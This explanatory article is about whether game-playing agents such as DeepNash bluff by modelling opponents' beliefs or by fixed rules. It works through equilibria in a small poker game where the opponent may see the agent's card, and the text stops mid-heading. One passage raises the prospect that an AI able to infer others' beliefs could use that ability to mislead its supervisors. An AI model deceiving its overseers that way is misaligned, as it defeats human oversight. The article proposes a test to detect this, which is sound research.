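# Testing whether a game-playing agent's bluffs respond to what its opponent has actually seen

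## Bluffing, hidden information and the question the test asks

Players of poker and Stratego bluff by acting as though a weak hand or piece were strong. Computer programs that learn these games also bluff, and the best now beat the strongest human players. A program might bluff because it has some representation of what its opponent believes, or it might have no such representation and bluff only because bluffing wins. One proposed way to tell which is to change what the opponent has observed, keep the program's own cards or pieces the same, and see whether its bluffing changes.

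### Games of hidden information

Game theorists say a game has imperfect information when some players know things that others do not. Poker is such a game because each player holds cards that the other cannot see, whereas in chess both players see the whole board. The hidden part of Texas hold'em, the best-known form of poker, is fairly small, since a player's two cards from a deck of 52 make only 1,326 possible hands.

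Stratego, a board game in which each player tries to capture the other's Flag, has far more hidden information. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on the nearest four rows of a ten-by-ten board, and the opponent sees where the pieces stand but not what they are. The players then take turns moving one piece. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, both players learn what the two pieces are, and the lower rank leaves the board (both leave if the ranks are equal). The strongest piece is the 10, or Marshal. The 2, or Scout, is weak but can move any number of empty squares in a straight line. The Spy loses to nearly everything but captures the 10 if the Spy attacks. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) put the number of possible piece configurations above 10<sup>33</sup>. Their program Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, the most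 decorated Stratego player in history, by 15 wins to 1 with 4 draws.

An *information set* is all the situations a player cannot tell apart, given what that player has observed so far. For example, a poker player who has seen only their own card is in an information set with one situation for each card the opponent might hold.

A *strategy*, which computer scientists usually call a policy, is a rule that gives the probability of each action at each of the player's own information sets. Siegfried (2006) uses a tennis example in *A Beautiful Math* to explain that "play aggressively" is not a strategy in this sense, because a strategy has to specify what to do in every circumstance that could come up. It can specify a certain action (rush the net after every serve) or give odds (rush the net after one serve in three), in which case game theorists call it a mixed strategy.

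An *equilibrium strategy* belongs to a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Players could announce their equilibrium strategies before the game and still have no reason to change them. Scientific American's *Professional Poker Players Know the Optimal Strategy but Don't Always Use It* illustrates this with rock-paper-scissors, where the equilibrium is to choose each shape at random with equal probability. This strategy is safe, but it doesn't take advantage of an opponent's predictable play. Against somebody who always throws paper, it wins only half of the decisive rounds on average, while a player who noticed the habit could win every round with scissors.

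A *bluff* is an action that represents a weak hand or piece as strong. *The emergence of bluff in poker-like games* (Guazzini and Vilone, 2009) quotes John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, whose 1944 book founded game theory, on two motives for bluffing. A player may want to give a false impression of strength when weak, or of weakness when strong. In a card game, the *bluff rate* is the share of weak hands on which the player bets.

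### A game with an Ace, a Queen and a King

Full poker is too large to solve on paper, so theorists work with simplified versions. The very small version used here has two players, the agent and the opponent, and a pot of 1 chip. The agent receives an Ace or a Queen with equal chance and looks at it. The opponent always holds a King, and both players know that. The Ace beats the King, and the Queen loses to it.

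The agent moves first and either bets 1 chip or checks, which means declining to bet. If it checks, the players show their cards and the higher card takes the pot. If it bets, the opponent can fold, which gives the agent the pot whatever its card, or call by matching the chip, in which case the higher card takes the pot and both bets. Ferguson and Ferguson, in *The Endgame in Poker*, study the general form of this game, which they call Basic Endgame, because the last betting round of a real two-player hand can come close to it.

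Counting from the moment the pot is on the table, these are the possible results in chips:

| Agent's card | Agent's action | Opponent's reply | Agent gains | Opponent gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ace | check | – | 1 | 0 |
| Ace | bet | fold | 1 | 0 |
| Ace | bet | call | 2 | −1 |
| Queen | check | – | 0 | 1 |
| Queen | bet | fold | 1 | 0 |
| Queen | bet | call | −1 | 2 |

The agent has two information sets, "I hold the Ace" and "I hold the Queen". The opponent has only one that requires a decision, "the agent has bet", and it covers both cards. So two numbers describe the agent's whole strategy, and one describes the opponent's.

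The agent always bets the Ace, because betting never earns less than checking and sometimes earns more. A check earns 1 chip, while a bet earns 1 if the opponent folds and 2 if the opponent calls.

For the Queen, let *c* be the probability that the opponent calls. A check earns nothing. A bet earns, on average,

(1 − *c*) × 1 + *c* × (−1) = 1 − 2*c*.

If the opponent calls less than half the time, this is positive and the agent should bet every Queen. If the opponent calls more than half the time, it is negative and the agent should bet none.

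Now take the opponent's side, and let *q* be the agent's bluff rate. The agent bets every Ace and a share *q* of the Queens, and the two cards are equally common, so a bet comes from a Queen with probability *q*/(1 + *q*) and from an Ace with probability 1/(1 + *q*). A call wins 2 chips from a Queen and loses 1 to an Ace. Its average result is therefore

(2*q* − 1)/(1 + *q*),

while a fold gives 0. The opponent should always call if *q* is above one half and always fold if *q* is below it.

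The only equilibrium is for the agent to bet every Ace and half of its Queens (*q* = 1/2) and for the opponent to call half of the bets (*c* = 1/2). If the agent bluffed with more than half of its Queens, the opponent would always call, and the agent would then do better by never bluffing. If it bluffed with fewer than half, the opponent would always fold, and the agent would do better by bluffing every time. Neither case is an equilibrium, so *q* must be 1/2. The agent bets some Queens and checks others only if both actions earn the same, so 1 − 2*c* = 0 and *c* = 1/2.

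The general formulas agree. With an ante of *a* from each player, a bet of *b* and a probability *P* of the winning card, Ferguson and Ferguson give a bluff rate of *b*/(2*a* + *b*) × *P*/(1 − *P*) and a folding rate of *b*/(2*a* + *b*), as long as *P* is not too high. Setting *a* = 1/2, *b* = 1 and *P* = 1/2 makes both rates one half. *Optimal Bluffing Strategies in Poker* gives formulas with the same answer and also works through a case where the bettor appears to have the better hand only a quarter of the time and the bet is the size of the pot. The right bluff rate then falls to one sixth, while the other player should still call half the time.

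The profit from bluffing comes from the Ace. When the opponent calls half of the bets, betting the Queen earns 0 on average, the same as checking. But the opponent has to call that often because it would lose too much by letting every bluff through, so the Ace earns 1.5 chips on average instead of 1. Over both cards, the agent averages 0.75 chips per hand. An agent that never bluffed would average only 0.5 against an opponent that had worked this out and folded to every bet. Both of von Neumann and Morgenstern's motives contribute to the result, since some of the opponent's folds give the Queen a pot it would otherwise have lost, and some of its calls give the Ace an extra chip.

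### No psychology in the arithmetic

The derivation does not depend on the players' nerves, faces or temperament. In *A Simplified Two-Person Poker*, Kuhn solves a game with a three-card deck and finds bluffing in the solution, contrary to the common view that bluffing is a psychological matter and puts poker out of reach of mathematics. The second player has a single optimal strategy, which includes betting the lowest card one time in three after the first player passes. Kuhn also shows that changing only the size of the bet can remove bluffing. Once the bet reaches twice the ante, there is a solution in which neither player bluffs.

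*When to Hold Em* (2021) rules out the psychological explanation more directly, with the question of whether it makes sense to bluff against a computer that plays perfectly. It does in the Ace-Queen-King game, where the agent gains by bluffing even though the derivation assumes an opponent that makes no mistakes.

Bluffing does not have to be random, either. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's model of poker, the first player bets with the highest and lowest hands and checks with those in between, so a player with a low enough hand bluffs every time. Norman's *Bluffing as a mixed strategy* shows that this equilibrium disappears once the player can choose among many bet sizes, and that in Norman's solution for that case, players with low hands do randomize. Whether an agent's bluffs look random or regular therefore depends on the game, and neither pattern is evidence that the agent is thinking.

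Much of the later argument depends on the difference between solving this game and playing its solution. Solving it required working out what the opponent should infer from a bet, which is that it comes from a Queen with probability *q*/(1 + *q*). The finished strategy has only two rules, to bet with an Ace and to bet half the time with a Queen, and a machine with a random-number generator could follow them without making that inference or representing an opponent at all.

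Learning can also produce bluffs without anyone solving the game. Guazzini and Vilone simulated four players who each kept a table of probabilities for folding, calling and raising, indexed by hand strength and pot size. Every action started with probability one third. After each hand, the probability of the last action rose if it had won chips and fell if it had lost them, with a special rule for folds. Over games of 2,000 hands, the players learned to raise more with strong hands, but their tables also had irregularities at middling hands that Guazzini and Vilone read as bluffing. This evidence is rather indirect, since the irregularities might also be noise. The tables did not record what other players believed, so any bluffing that emerged did so without that information.

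### The bluffs of DeepNash

Mindless bluffing is easy to imagine in a three-card game, but harder to imagine when watching a good Stratego program. DeepNash, which DeepMind trained by self-play, won 42 of 50 ranked matches against strong human players on the Gravon games server in April 2022. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) describes three of its bluffs from matches on that server.

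In the best known of them, DeepNash used an unrevealed piece to chase a revealed 8. Among pieces that can move, only a 9 or a 10 beats an 8. DeepMind's announcement, *Mastering Stratego, the classic game of imperfect information* (Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues, 2022), adds that DeepNash had already lost its only 9. A human player who assumes that nobody chases an 8 with a piece the 8 could beat will conclude that the pursuer is the 10. The opponent acted as if they had drawn that conclusion and led the chaser towards their Spy, the one piece that can ambush a 10. The chaser was a Scout, and it captured the Spy, which was the opponent's best defence against DeepNash's real 10.

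In another episode, DeepNash did the opposite and played a strong piece as if it were weak. It advanced its actual 10, still unrevealed, and the opponent apparently took the move for a bluff by a weaker piece, possibly the Spy. The opponent attacked with an 8 and lost it. Perolat and colleagues call this negative bluffing, and it matches the motive of feigning weakness that von Neumann and Morgenstern had described for poker.

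In the remaining, more indirect case, DeepNash moved an unrevealed Scout close to the opponent's 10, where a player would want a Spy. A few moves later, DeepNash's 7 captured the opponent's 5. This won a piece and also stopped the 5 from capturing the Scout, which would have revealed that the Scout was not a Spy.

It is hard to describe any of this without mentioning what the opponent thinks, which is surely why observers see mind-reading in it. A person who chased the 8 with a Scout would probably have thought something like "they know my 9 is gone, so they will take this for the 10". Von Neumann described bluffing this way, as "asking yourself what is the other man going to think I mean to do". *Stratego Master*, an article on DeepNash from the education company DeepLearning.AI, ends with the question of whether the program could have developed a theory of mind, the psychologist's term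 for the ability to attribute beliefs and wishes to others.

Perolat and colleagues are more careful, noting that they describe the play as a human observer would naturally interpret it, including when they use words like "deception" and "bluffing". Their examples are three episodes chosen as illustrations, and they do not report how often DeepNash chased strong pieces with weak ones, or how often an opponent took the Scout instead of retreating. The episodes show that DeepNash makes moves that work as bluffs against good players, without establishing what produces them.

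### Two explanations and a way to separate them

One explanation is that the agent follows a rule that depends only on its own information. Over a very large number of practice games, chasing an 8 with a Scout in positions like that one led to wins more often than the alternatives did, so training made the move more likely. On this account, the Scout's chase is the Stratego counterpart of "Queen: bet half the time". The agent gets a probability from its own information without representing the opponent's beliefs, although those beliefs do explain why the rule works.

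The other explanation is that the agent tracks its opponent's beliefs. A *belief-tracking agent* works out what the opponent believes from what the opponent has seen, and chooses its action accordingly. It would chase the 8 because it had worked out that this opponent, having seen the 9 fall, would think the chaser was the 10.

Knowing how a program was designed is not enough to choose between them. DeepNash's designers gave it no explicit model of its opponent, but a large neural network might learn something that serves the same purpose. Conversely, the word "belief" in a program's description can wrongly suggest that the program tracks what its opponent thinks. Ataraxos has what Sokota and colleagues call a belief network, but this network predicts which pieces the opponent is hiding. A belief-tracking agent needs to estimate what the opponent thinks about the *agent's* pieces.

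Ordinary play also can't show whether an agent's bluffs respond to what its opponent has seen. In the Ace-Queen-King game the opponent never sees the agent's card, so what the opponent has seen is the same on every hand. A belief-tracking agent that plays the equilibrium bets half of its Queens, and so does an agent with a two-line rule. A record of 1,000 Queens and about 500 bets fits both agents equally well, and a record of a million Queens would not help tell them apart.

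The proposed test therefore changes what the opponent has observed, which ordinary play holds constant, while keeping the agent's own cards or pieces fixed. This is an *opponent-information change*. In the card game, the opponent might see the agent's card on some hands before the agent acts. The card and the chips stay the same, but an opponent who has seen a Queen will call every bet, so a bluff loses one more chip than a check. An agent that works from the opponent's beliefs should stop bluffing on those hands, while an agent that follows a fixed rule, such as betting half the time with a Queen, will carry on as before. Stratego offers a similar comparison between a Scout that the opponent has never identified and one exposed in an earlier battle, which can no longer pass for a 10.

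The difference matters to anyone who wants a narrow AI system with no model of other minds. A system that can work out what others believe could also use that ability to mislead its supervisors, while a betting rule is no help in doing so. A developer cannot tell from skilful bluffing alone which of the two they have built, so they need a test that distinguishes them.

A belief-tracking agent can track a change in what its opponent has seen only if that change reaches the agent's own observations. Ferguson and Ferguson mention a casino in California where somebody watched the cards through a hole in the ceiling and passed the information to a player at the table. However well the victims understood other people, they could not adjust their bluffing because they did not know about the hole. A change that does not reach the agent's observations, like this one, is a *hidden change*, and one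 that does is a *visible change*.

But a fixed rule can also respond to a visible change. Once the agent can observe that the opponent has looked at its card, the look is part of the agent's own information set, and its strategy may contain a separate entry for it, such as "Queen, and the opponent has seen it: check". An agent with that entry would stop bluffing at the right moment without understanding its opponent any better than before. It is therefore easy to read too much into a fall in the bluff rate. How strong the evidence is depends on which games the agent learned from and on exactly what each kind of agent would do in the changed game.

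## Working out what each kind of agent should do

When a change in what the opponent has seen is hidden, an agent playing an equilibrium strategy should bluff at the same rate as before, but so should a belief-tracking agent. For visible changes, the argument for a constant rate mostly fails, so a shift doesn't by itself show that the agent is doing more than playing an equilibrium strategy. The right prediction then comes from solving a larger game.

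### The fixed-function argument

An agent's strategy depends only on its own information sets. *Bayes' Bluff* (2012), a paper on modelling poker opponents, lists the contents of an information set in poker as the actions of all players so far, the public cards and the player's own private cards, so the set excludes what only the opponent has seen.

In the Ace-Queen-King game, an equilibrium strategy therefore has a single entry for the Queen, which is to bet half the time. If the experimenter lets the opponent see the agent's Queen, this argument implies that the agent will still bet half the time, because the strategy is a fixed function and its input has not changed.

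But the argument depends on whether the change reaches the agent's input, not on whether the strategy is an equilibrium. It applies equally to an agent that bets every Queen, one that never bets a Queen, and a belief-tracking agent, which can infer the opponent's beliefs only from its own observations. So it can't distinguish equilibrium agents from belief-tracking ones.

### When the agent cannot see the change

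Let *o* be everything the agent has observed. Any agent turns *o* into a probability of betting, whether by looking it up in a table or by a long calculation about the opponent's state of mind. A change hidden from the agent doesn't alter *o*, so it doesn't alter that probability. Every agent's bluff rate should therefore stay flat after a hidden change, so a flat rate is not evidence against belief tracking.

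Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023) make this point more generally in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, using causal games, which are models for working out the effects of intervening in a game. They separate interventions that the players know about when they choose their strategies (pre-policy) from those they don't (post-policy). To find the effect of a post-policy intervention, one solves the original game and then alters it. For a pre-policy intervention, one alters the game first and then solves it.

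Hammond and colleagues give the example of a firm that can see whether a job applicant went to university but not whether the applicant is hard-working. If somebody forces a worker to go to university without the firm's knowledge, the firm's hiring rule stays the same. If the firm knows that a lottery decides who goes, a degree no longer signals anything about the worker, and the firm does best to offer everyone a job. They point out that the difference is in what the players know when they decide, not in the order of events. *Discovering Agents* (2022) adds that players cannot adapt to a post-policy intervention even when it makes their strategies irrational.

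If the opponent secretly looks at the agent's card, this is a post-policy intervention, meaning that the agent can't change its policy in response. It will keep betting half the time it holds a Queen, and lose a chip each time it does.

If the agent is still learning, "everything the agent has observed" includes the results of earlier hands. In the simpler of the two models that Guazzini and Vilone simulated, each of the two players has a probability of betting with each card. When a player bets and loses, the probability for that card is multiplied by a learning factor between 0 and 1. When a player bets and wins, the probability moves towards 1. With a learning factor of 0.5, an agent that starts by betting half of its Queens would bet a quarter of them after one lost bluff and an eighth after two. If the opponent secretly saw every card, such an agent would soon stop bluffing, even if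 it never detected the looking and had no model of what its opponent believes. For a clean comparison, an experimenter has to switch learning off or reset the agent between hands.

Information can also leak within a hand. In poker with several betting rounds, an opponent who has seen the agent's cards may bet differently early on, and the agent may notice this before it decides whether to bluff. The Ace-Queen-King game avoids this problem because the agent acts first.

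### When the agent can see the change

When the agent can see that its opponent has looked, that look becomes part of the agent's information set, so the strategy can have a separate entry for it. The fixed-function argument then applies only to a policy that was solved for the original game and either cannot register the look or ignores it.

The two-line rule for the Ace-Queen-King game, for example, cannot respond to whether the opponent has looked, because its only input is the card. Neural networks are less predictable. A network might have an input for "the opponent has looked" that was always set to zero in training. When the experimenter sets it to one, weights that training never adjusted begin to affect the output, and the bluff rate could rise, fall or stay the same. A fall would look like a sensible reaction to the opponent's knowledge, but it would result from the arbitrary initial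 values of those weights.

"Visible" has a slightly different meaning in the literature on causal games. Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024), in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, call an intervention visible to an agent if the agent has an opportunity to adapt its policy to it. They allow an intervention to be visible to only some players, whereas earlier work had assumed that either everyone or no one could adapt. A network that finished training before the experimenter introduced looks may receive the news of a look, which makes the change visible in the sense used here. The change is not visible to the network in Mishra and colleagues' sense, because it had no opportunity to work out a new policy.

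In Stratego, battles make many of these changes visible, since each player knows which of its own pieces the other has identified. Sokota and colleagues give Ataraxos this information directly, through inputs that mark which of its pieces are still hidden. A good Stratego policy can therefore treat an exposed Scout differently from a hidden one, and the fixed-function argument gives no reason to expect otherwise.

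### A game in which the opponent may have looked

To find out what an equilibrium agent should do about looks, we have to write the looks into the rules and solve the resulting *enlarged game*. Economists studying spying and leaks do the same. In *Games with Espionage*, Solan and Yariv let players buy noisy information about their opponents' plans, and find that this changes the set of equilibria. *Mechanism Design with Information Leakage* (2025) gives each player a "leakage type" that determines which of the other players' actions that player sees. These actions become part of the player's private history, and the players update their beliefs accordingly.

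In the enlarged card game, the opponent looks at the agent's card with probability *q* before responding to a bet. Both players know *q*, but only the opponent knows on which hands it has looked. (In the calculation for the ordinary game, *q* was the bluff rate. From here on, the bluff rate is *r*.) The pot and the bet are still 1 chip each.

An opponent who has looked has an easy decision. It calls a bet from a Queen and wins 2 chips, and it folds to a bet from an Ace because calling would lose 1. Let *c* be the probability that an opponent who has *not* looked calls a bet. When the agent bets a Queen, it loses 1 chip if the opponent has looked and earns 1 − 2*c* on average if not. Its overall average is

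−*q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − 2*c*),

while a check earns 0.

An opponent who has not looked learns nothing about the agent's card from that fact, because the chance of a look does not depend on the card. As in the ordinary game, this opponent should always call if *r* is above one half and always fold if *r* is below it.

Suppose first that *q* is less than 1/2:

- If the agent bluffed with more than half of its Queens, an opponent who had not looked would always call. The opponent would then call every bluff, and the agent would do better by never bluffing.
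- If the agent bluffed with fewer than half, an opponent who had not looked would always fold. A bluff would then earn 1 − 2*q*, which is positive, and the agent would do better by bluffing every time.

Neither is an equilibrium, so the bluff rate must be exactly 1/2, the same as when nobody can look. What changes is the opponent's calling rate. Betting and checking a Queen must again earn the same, which means −*q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − 2*c*) = 0, or

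*c* = (1 − *q*/(1 − *q*))/2.

At *q* = 0.3 this comes to about 0.29, down from 0.5 in the ordinary game.

If *q* is greater than 1/2, the agent should never bluff, because 1 − 2*q* is negative and a bluff loses money even when every opponent who has not looked folds. An opponent who has not looked should then fold to any bet, because the agent bets only with an Ace.

| Chance of a look (*q*) | Agent's bluff rate | Opponent's calling rate without a look | Agent's average chips per hand |
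|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 1/2 | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| 0.3 | 1/2 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| 0.4 | 1/2 | 0.17 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | anything from 0 to 1/2 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

The agent bluffs just as often when there is a 40% chance that the opponent knows its card, because bluffing breaks even when the opponent calls half of the agent's bets with Queens, whether it knows the card or is guessing. At *q* = 0.3, the opponent calls 30% of these bets because it has seen the Queen and another 20% by guessing. Once it calls more than half of them from looks alone, guessing less often cannot bring the total back down to half, and bluffing is no longer worthwhile.

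The looks reduce the agent's average payoff linearly, from 0.75 chips at *q* = 0 to 0.50 at *q* = 1/2, because the Ace gets fewer calls.

A policy fixed for the original game is therefore also an equilibrium policy for the enlarged game at every *q* below 1/2. If an experimenter tells the agent that there is a 30% chance of a look and its bluffing doesn't change, the experimenter can't tell whether the agent took the looks into account correctly or has no way of registering them.

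Other games with leaks sometimes behave similarly. In *Simultaneous games with purchase of randomly supplied perfect information* (2020), one player can pay for a chance to learn the other's move. In some of the paper's cases, that player pays more as information gets cheaper, and adjusts its strategy to keep the other player indifferent. In the card game, the falling calling rate also keeps the other player indifferent.

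*Intelligence Breakthroughs* (Bils, Judd and Smith, 2024) analyses a model of wartime spying that also has a threshold. A "Target" sends messages that a "Spy" may be able to read, and incurs a penalty for each false message. The Target always tells the truth if the probability that the Spy is listening is no higher than that penalty. Above the threshold, it starts to mix in false messages, at first only rarely. The card game instead has a sudden drop at its threshold, so knowing that a threshold exists is not enough to predict whether the change will be gradual or sudden.

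Some games may have no flat region at all. *Security Games with Information Leakage* (2015) considers a defender who has to spread a few guards over several targets when an attacker may find out whether one of the targets is protected. In this game, the possible leak changes the defender's best way of randomizing. An experimenter therefore can't apply the card game's predictions to another game without solving that game as well.

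### The threshold for other bets

The threshold of 1/2 comes from the bet being the same size as the pot. In general, a bluff wins the pot if the opponent folds and loses the bet if the opponent calls. If every opponent who has not looked folds, a bluff earns (1 − *q*) × pot − *q* × bet on average. This is positive as long as *q* is below

pot/(pot + bet).

The same ratio appears in *Optimal Bluffing Strategies in Poker* as the ordinary calling rate. With a pot of *K* chips and a bet of 1, the opponent should call with probability *K*/(1 + *K*). The two numbers are equal because looks can replace guesses only until looks account for every call the ordinary game requires.

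For a bet of half the pot, the threshold is 2/3 and the ordinary bluff rate is 1/3. For a bet of twice the pot, the threshold is 1/3 and the ordinary bluff rate is 2/3. A large bet therefore suits the test better, because the bluff rate has further to fall and a smaller chance of a look will lower it. These bluff rates assume that the agent is equally likely to hold a winning or a losing card and knows which it has. *Most Important Fundamental Rule of Poker Strategy* (2019) shows how much the equilibrium depends on the cards. When both players are equally likely to hold any of ten cards, the first player sometimes bets weak hands and checks strong ones. But a player who always holds a medium card against an opponent with either a very strong or a very weak one should never bet first.

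The predictions are also less certain than they appear in the table. With *q* below the threshold, the agent earns the same from betting a Queen as from checking it if the opponent calls at the equilibrium rate. The agent has a reason to keep its bluff rate at 1/2 only if opponents exploit other rates, so training may produce a different one. Just above the threshold, at *q* = 0.55, a bluff loses only 0.1 chips on average against an opponent who folds whenever it has not looked, so an agent with imperfect training might well go on bluffing. At *q* = 0.9 the loss is 0.8 chips, which is much easier to detect in training.

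The calculation above also assumes that each hand stands alone. In a long match, an opponent with secret information may prefer to hide it. *Strategically Acting on Information* (Wang, 2024) describes an experimental study by Lee of a two-stage game of hide-and-seek in which the seeker sometimes sees where the hider has gone, and the hider can leave after the first stage. If the first stage is worth a lot, an informed seeker uses the information at once, but if it is worth little, the seeker pretends not to know and waits. Similarly, Bils and colleagues find that their Spy sometimes behaves as though it were not listening so that the Target will become less careful. A card player who had seen a Queen might also fold sometimes so that the other player keeps bluffing. The calculation would then be wrong, because it assumes that an opponent who has looked calls every Queen.

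### An opponent who has not adjusted

In the equilibrium, an opponent who has not looked calls less often than before. But suppose it carries on calling half the time, out of habit or because somebody programmed it to. A bluff then breaks even on hands without a look and loses 1 chip on hands with one, so its average result is

−*q* + (1 − *q*) × 0 = −*q*.

This is negative for any *q* above 0, so the agent should stop bluffing against such an opponent if there is any chance of a look.

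So at *q* = 0.3 there are two defensible bluff rates, 1/2 and 0, and the choice between them depends on how the agent expects the opponent to play. The agent's average earnings in chips per hand are as follows:

| Agent's bluff rate at *q* = 0.3 | Opponent calls half the time without a look | Opponent always folds without a look |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0 | 0.675 | 0.50 |

Bluffing at the equilibrium rate is safe because it earns 0.60 against both opponents. An agent that never bluffs does better against the opponent who calls out of habit, but worse against the one who has noticed that the agent bets only with Aces. *Observable Perfect Equilibrium* (2022) argues that a player should follow the equilibrium only when they know nothing about how the opponent reasons. According to the paper, a player who knows anything about this, for example from the opponent's past hands, should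 use it and depart from the equilibrium.

To choose an action, a belief-tracking agent must work out what the opponent believes and forecast how the opponent will act on that belief. This makes the agent's behavior harder to predict. Two agents could agree completely about what the opponent has seen, yet one might bluff more because it expects the opponent to call less often.

An agent can bluff less at a small *q* without tracking beliefs. For example, a network trained against a fixed opponent that always called half the time without a look would learn to stop bluffing at small *q* because bluffs lost money there. Before predicting anything for *q* below the threshold, an experimenter needs to know which opponents the agent trained against.

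### A look that both players know about

In the simplest visible change, both players know on each hand whether the opponent has looked. If the opponent hasn't looked, they play the ordinary game, and the agent should bluff with half of its Queens. If the opponent has looked, it will call any bet from a Queen, so the agent should never bluff. Because the agent knows which case it is in, the chance of a look no longer affects how it should play.

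This condition gives a much clearer prediction than the secret look. The bluff rate should fall from 1/2 to 0 whatever the opponent does on hands without a look, and every mistake loses a full chip.

An opponent who has seen the agent's Ace folds to a bet, so the agent wins 1 chip whether it bets or checks. The equilibrium therefore does not determine how often the agent should bet its Aces after a look. The same tie arises with a secret look when *q* is above the threshold, because the opponent then folds whenever the agent bets an Ace. Betting fewer Aces after a look does not show that an agent has become confused or generally timid.

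In a further case, only the agent learns whether a look took place. Mishra and colleagues' framework allows for such changes, which they illustrate with a prisoner's dilemma in which only one prisoner hears that the payoffs have changed. In the card game, suppose the opponent believes it is playing the secret-look game with *q* = 0.3, and so calls 29% of bets when it has not looked. Somebody privately tells the agent that there was no look on this hand. A bluff now earns 1 − 2 × 0.29, or about 0.43 chips, and the agent should bet *every* Queen. The opponent is calling less often to allow for looks on other hands, and the agent can exploit this because it knows the opponent has not looked on this one.

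### The predictions side by side

The table below gives the expected bluff rate for three agents. The policy fixed for the original game cannot register looks. The equilibrium policy for the enlarged game comes from training with both secret looks and looks that both players know about. The belief-tracking agent works out the opponent's beliefs again in each case, and bluffs at the equilibrium rate when betting and checking a Queen earn the same.

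| Condition | Policy fixed for the original game | Equilibrium policy for the enlarged game | Belief-tracking agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary play | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Hidden look, agent unaware that looks are possible | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Secret look, known chance *q* = 0.3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 if it expects the opponent to call less often; 0 if it expects the usual calls |
| Secret look, known chance *q* = 0.7 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
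| Both players know there was a look | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Both players know there was no look | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Agent privately learns there was no look, opponent believes *q* = 0.3 (not in training) | 1/2 | not determined | 1 |

The policy fixed for the original game differs from the other two agents when there is a known look or a high chance of a secret one, so a fall in the bluff rate under either condition rules it out. Such a fall does not distinguish between the other two agents, whose predictions differ only at *q* = 0.3. Even there, their predictions match if the belief-tracking agent expects its opponent to adjust.

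This agreement extends beyond the card game. Any belief-tracking agent bets with a definite probability at each information set it meets in training. A second agent could store those probabilities in a table and simply look up what to do. The two agents would behave identically in training conditions, so playing more hands under those conditions could not distinguish them. Training by self-play can produce such a table without help from a belief-tracking agent, because following an entry such as "check with a Queen the opponent has seen" wins more chips than the alternatives.

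The agents can differ only at information sets outside the list. The table has no entry there, but the belief-tracking agent can still consider what the opponent has seen and what it will conclude. Equilibrium theory may not settle what an agent should do at these information sets, since it gives predictions only for a game that someone has written down. Even within that game, it can leave players' beliefs undetermined. In *Mechanism Design with Information Leakage*, for instance, Bayes' rule fixes a player's beliefs only at histories that can occur when everyone follows the equilibrium. At other histories, the equilibrium definition allows any belief about the other players' types.

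Unlike a table, a real network will output some bluff rate for any input, so the choice of new condition matters. If a network has trained at *q* = 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9, then *q* = 0.8 is technically new, but the network can get it right by outputting a bluff rate close to those it learned for 0.7 and 0.9. The test needs a condition where the correct answer differs from the one for the nearest familiar case.

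The private message about the look has this property. The familiar bluff rate is 1/2 whether the network treats a hand with this message like one that both players know is safe or like an ordinary hand at *q* = 0.3, but an agent that follows the opponent's beliefs should bet every Queen. The situation is difficult to convey because the agent's observations have to show that the opponent doesn't know about the message. A network whose only inputs are the card, the value of *q* and a marker for looks cannot receive that fact, so failing the test would not show whether it can reason.

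It is easier to set up a misinformed opponent. For example, the opponent could see that the agent has an Ace, and the dealer could then swap it for a Queen while only the agent is watching. In training, the agent always checked the Queen when the opponent had looked at its card, but this opponent will fold to a bet because it thinks the agent still has the Ace.

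## Finding where the opponent's information enters the agent

The swapped-card condition works only if the agent can represent that its opponent saw an Ace. Many game-playing programs have no input for such a fact, and the others store it in different places, such as a grid of probabilities or a simulated opponent. An experimenter has to find where the agent stores this information before deciding how to change it.

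### Tables computed by regret minimisation

Poker researchers usually compute equilibrium strategies with *counterfactual regret minimisation* (CFR). The program goes through the game many times, playing both sides. For every action at every information set, it keeps a running total, called the action's *regret*, of how much more that action would have earned than the strategy in use at the time. On the next pass, the program plays only actions with positive regret, in proportion to that regret.

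In the Ace-Queen-King game, suppose both players begin by choosing each action half the time. Half of the agent's bets are then made with Queens, so a call earns the opponent 0.5 chips on average, while a fold earns nothing. On the second pass, the opponent therefore calls every bet, and each bluff loses a chip. On the third pass, the agent checks every Queen and bets only with Aces, so the opponent's calls lose. On the fourth pass, the opponent calls a quarter of the bets. The strategies keep swinging, but their averages over all passes approach the equilibrium rates of one half. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the remaining error is at most a constant divided by the square root of the number of passes.

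The word "counterfactual" refers to how the program weights each situation. The weight depends on how likely chance and the other player are to bring the situation about, but not on how likely the player's own strategy is to do so. The program can therefore keep improving its entries for situations that its current strategy avoids.

CFR's finished strategy is a table with one row for each information set. *No-Regret Learning in Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Recall* (2012) points out that CFR has to store one regret for each pair of information set and action. In the card game, that makes six regrets, four for the agent and two for the opponent.

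The rules of the original game don't include an announcement that the opponent has looked at the program's card, so the announcement belongs to no information set and has no row in the program's strategy table. If the experimenter ignores the announcement, the program reads the ordinary Queen row and bets half the time. If the experimenter instead writes a rule that sends "Queen, and the opponent has seen it" to some other row, the experimenter has chosen the bluff rate. Programs for large games often solve a smaller version and translate real situations into it. If a programmer decides how to translate a look, the programmer has likewise chosen the bluff rate.

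A real answer requires adding the look to the rules and running CFR again. If both players know about each look, the agent's table grows from two rows to four, and the experimenter can compare the row for a Queen the opponent has seen with the row for a Queen it hasn't. If the looks are secret, the table still has only two rows. The chance of a look, *q*, affects the numbers in those rows but doesn't divide them into separate rows, so each value of *q* needs its own table.

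This method is exact but can only handle games of limited size. A version called CFR+ was key to solving two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes, which *Student of Games* (2021) describes as the largest imperfect-information game solved up to then. Perolat and colleagues put the limit for compressed tables at around 10<sup>14</sup> information sets, far too few for Stratego.

### How DeepNash registers its exposed pieces

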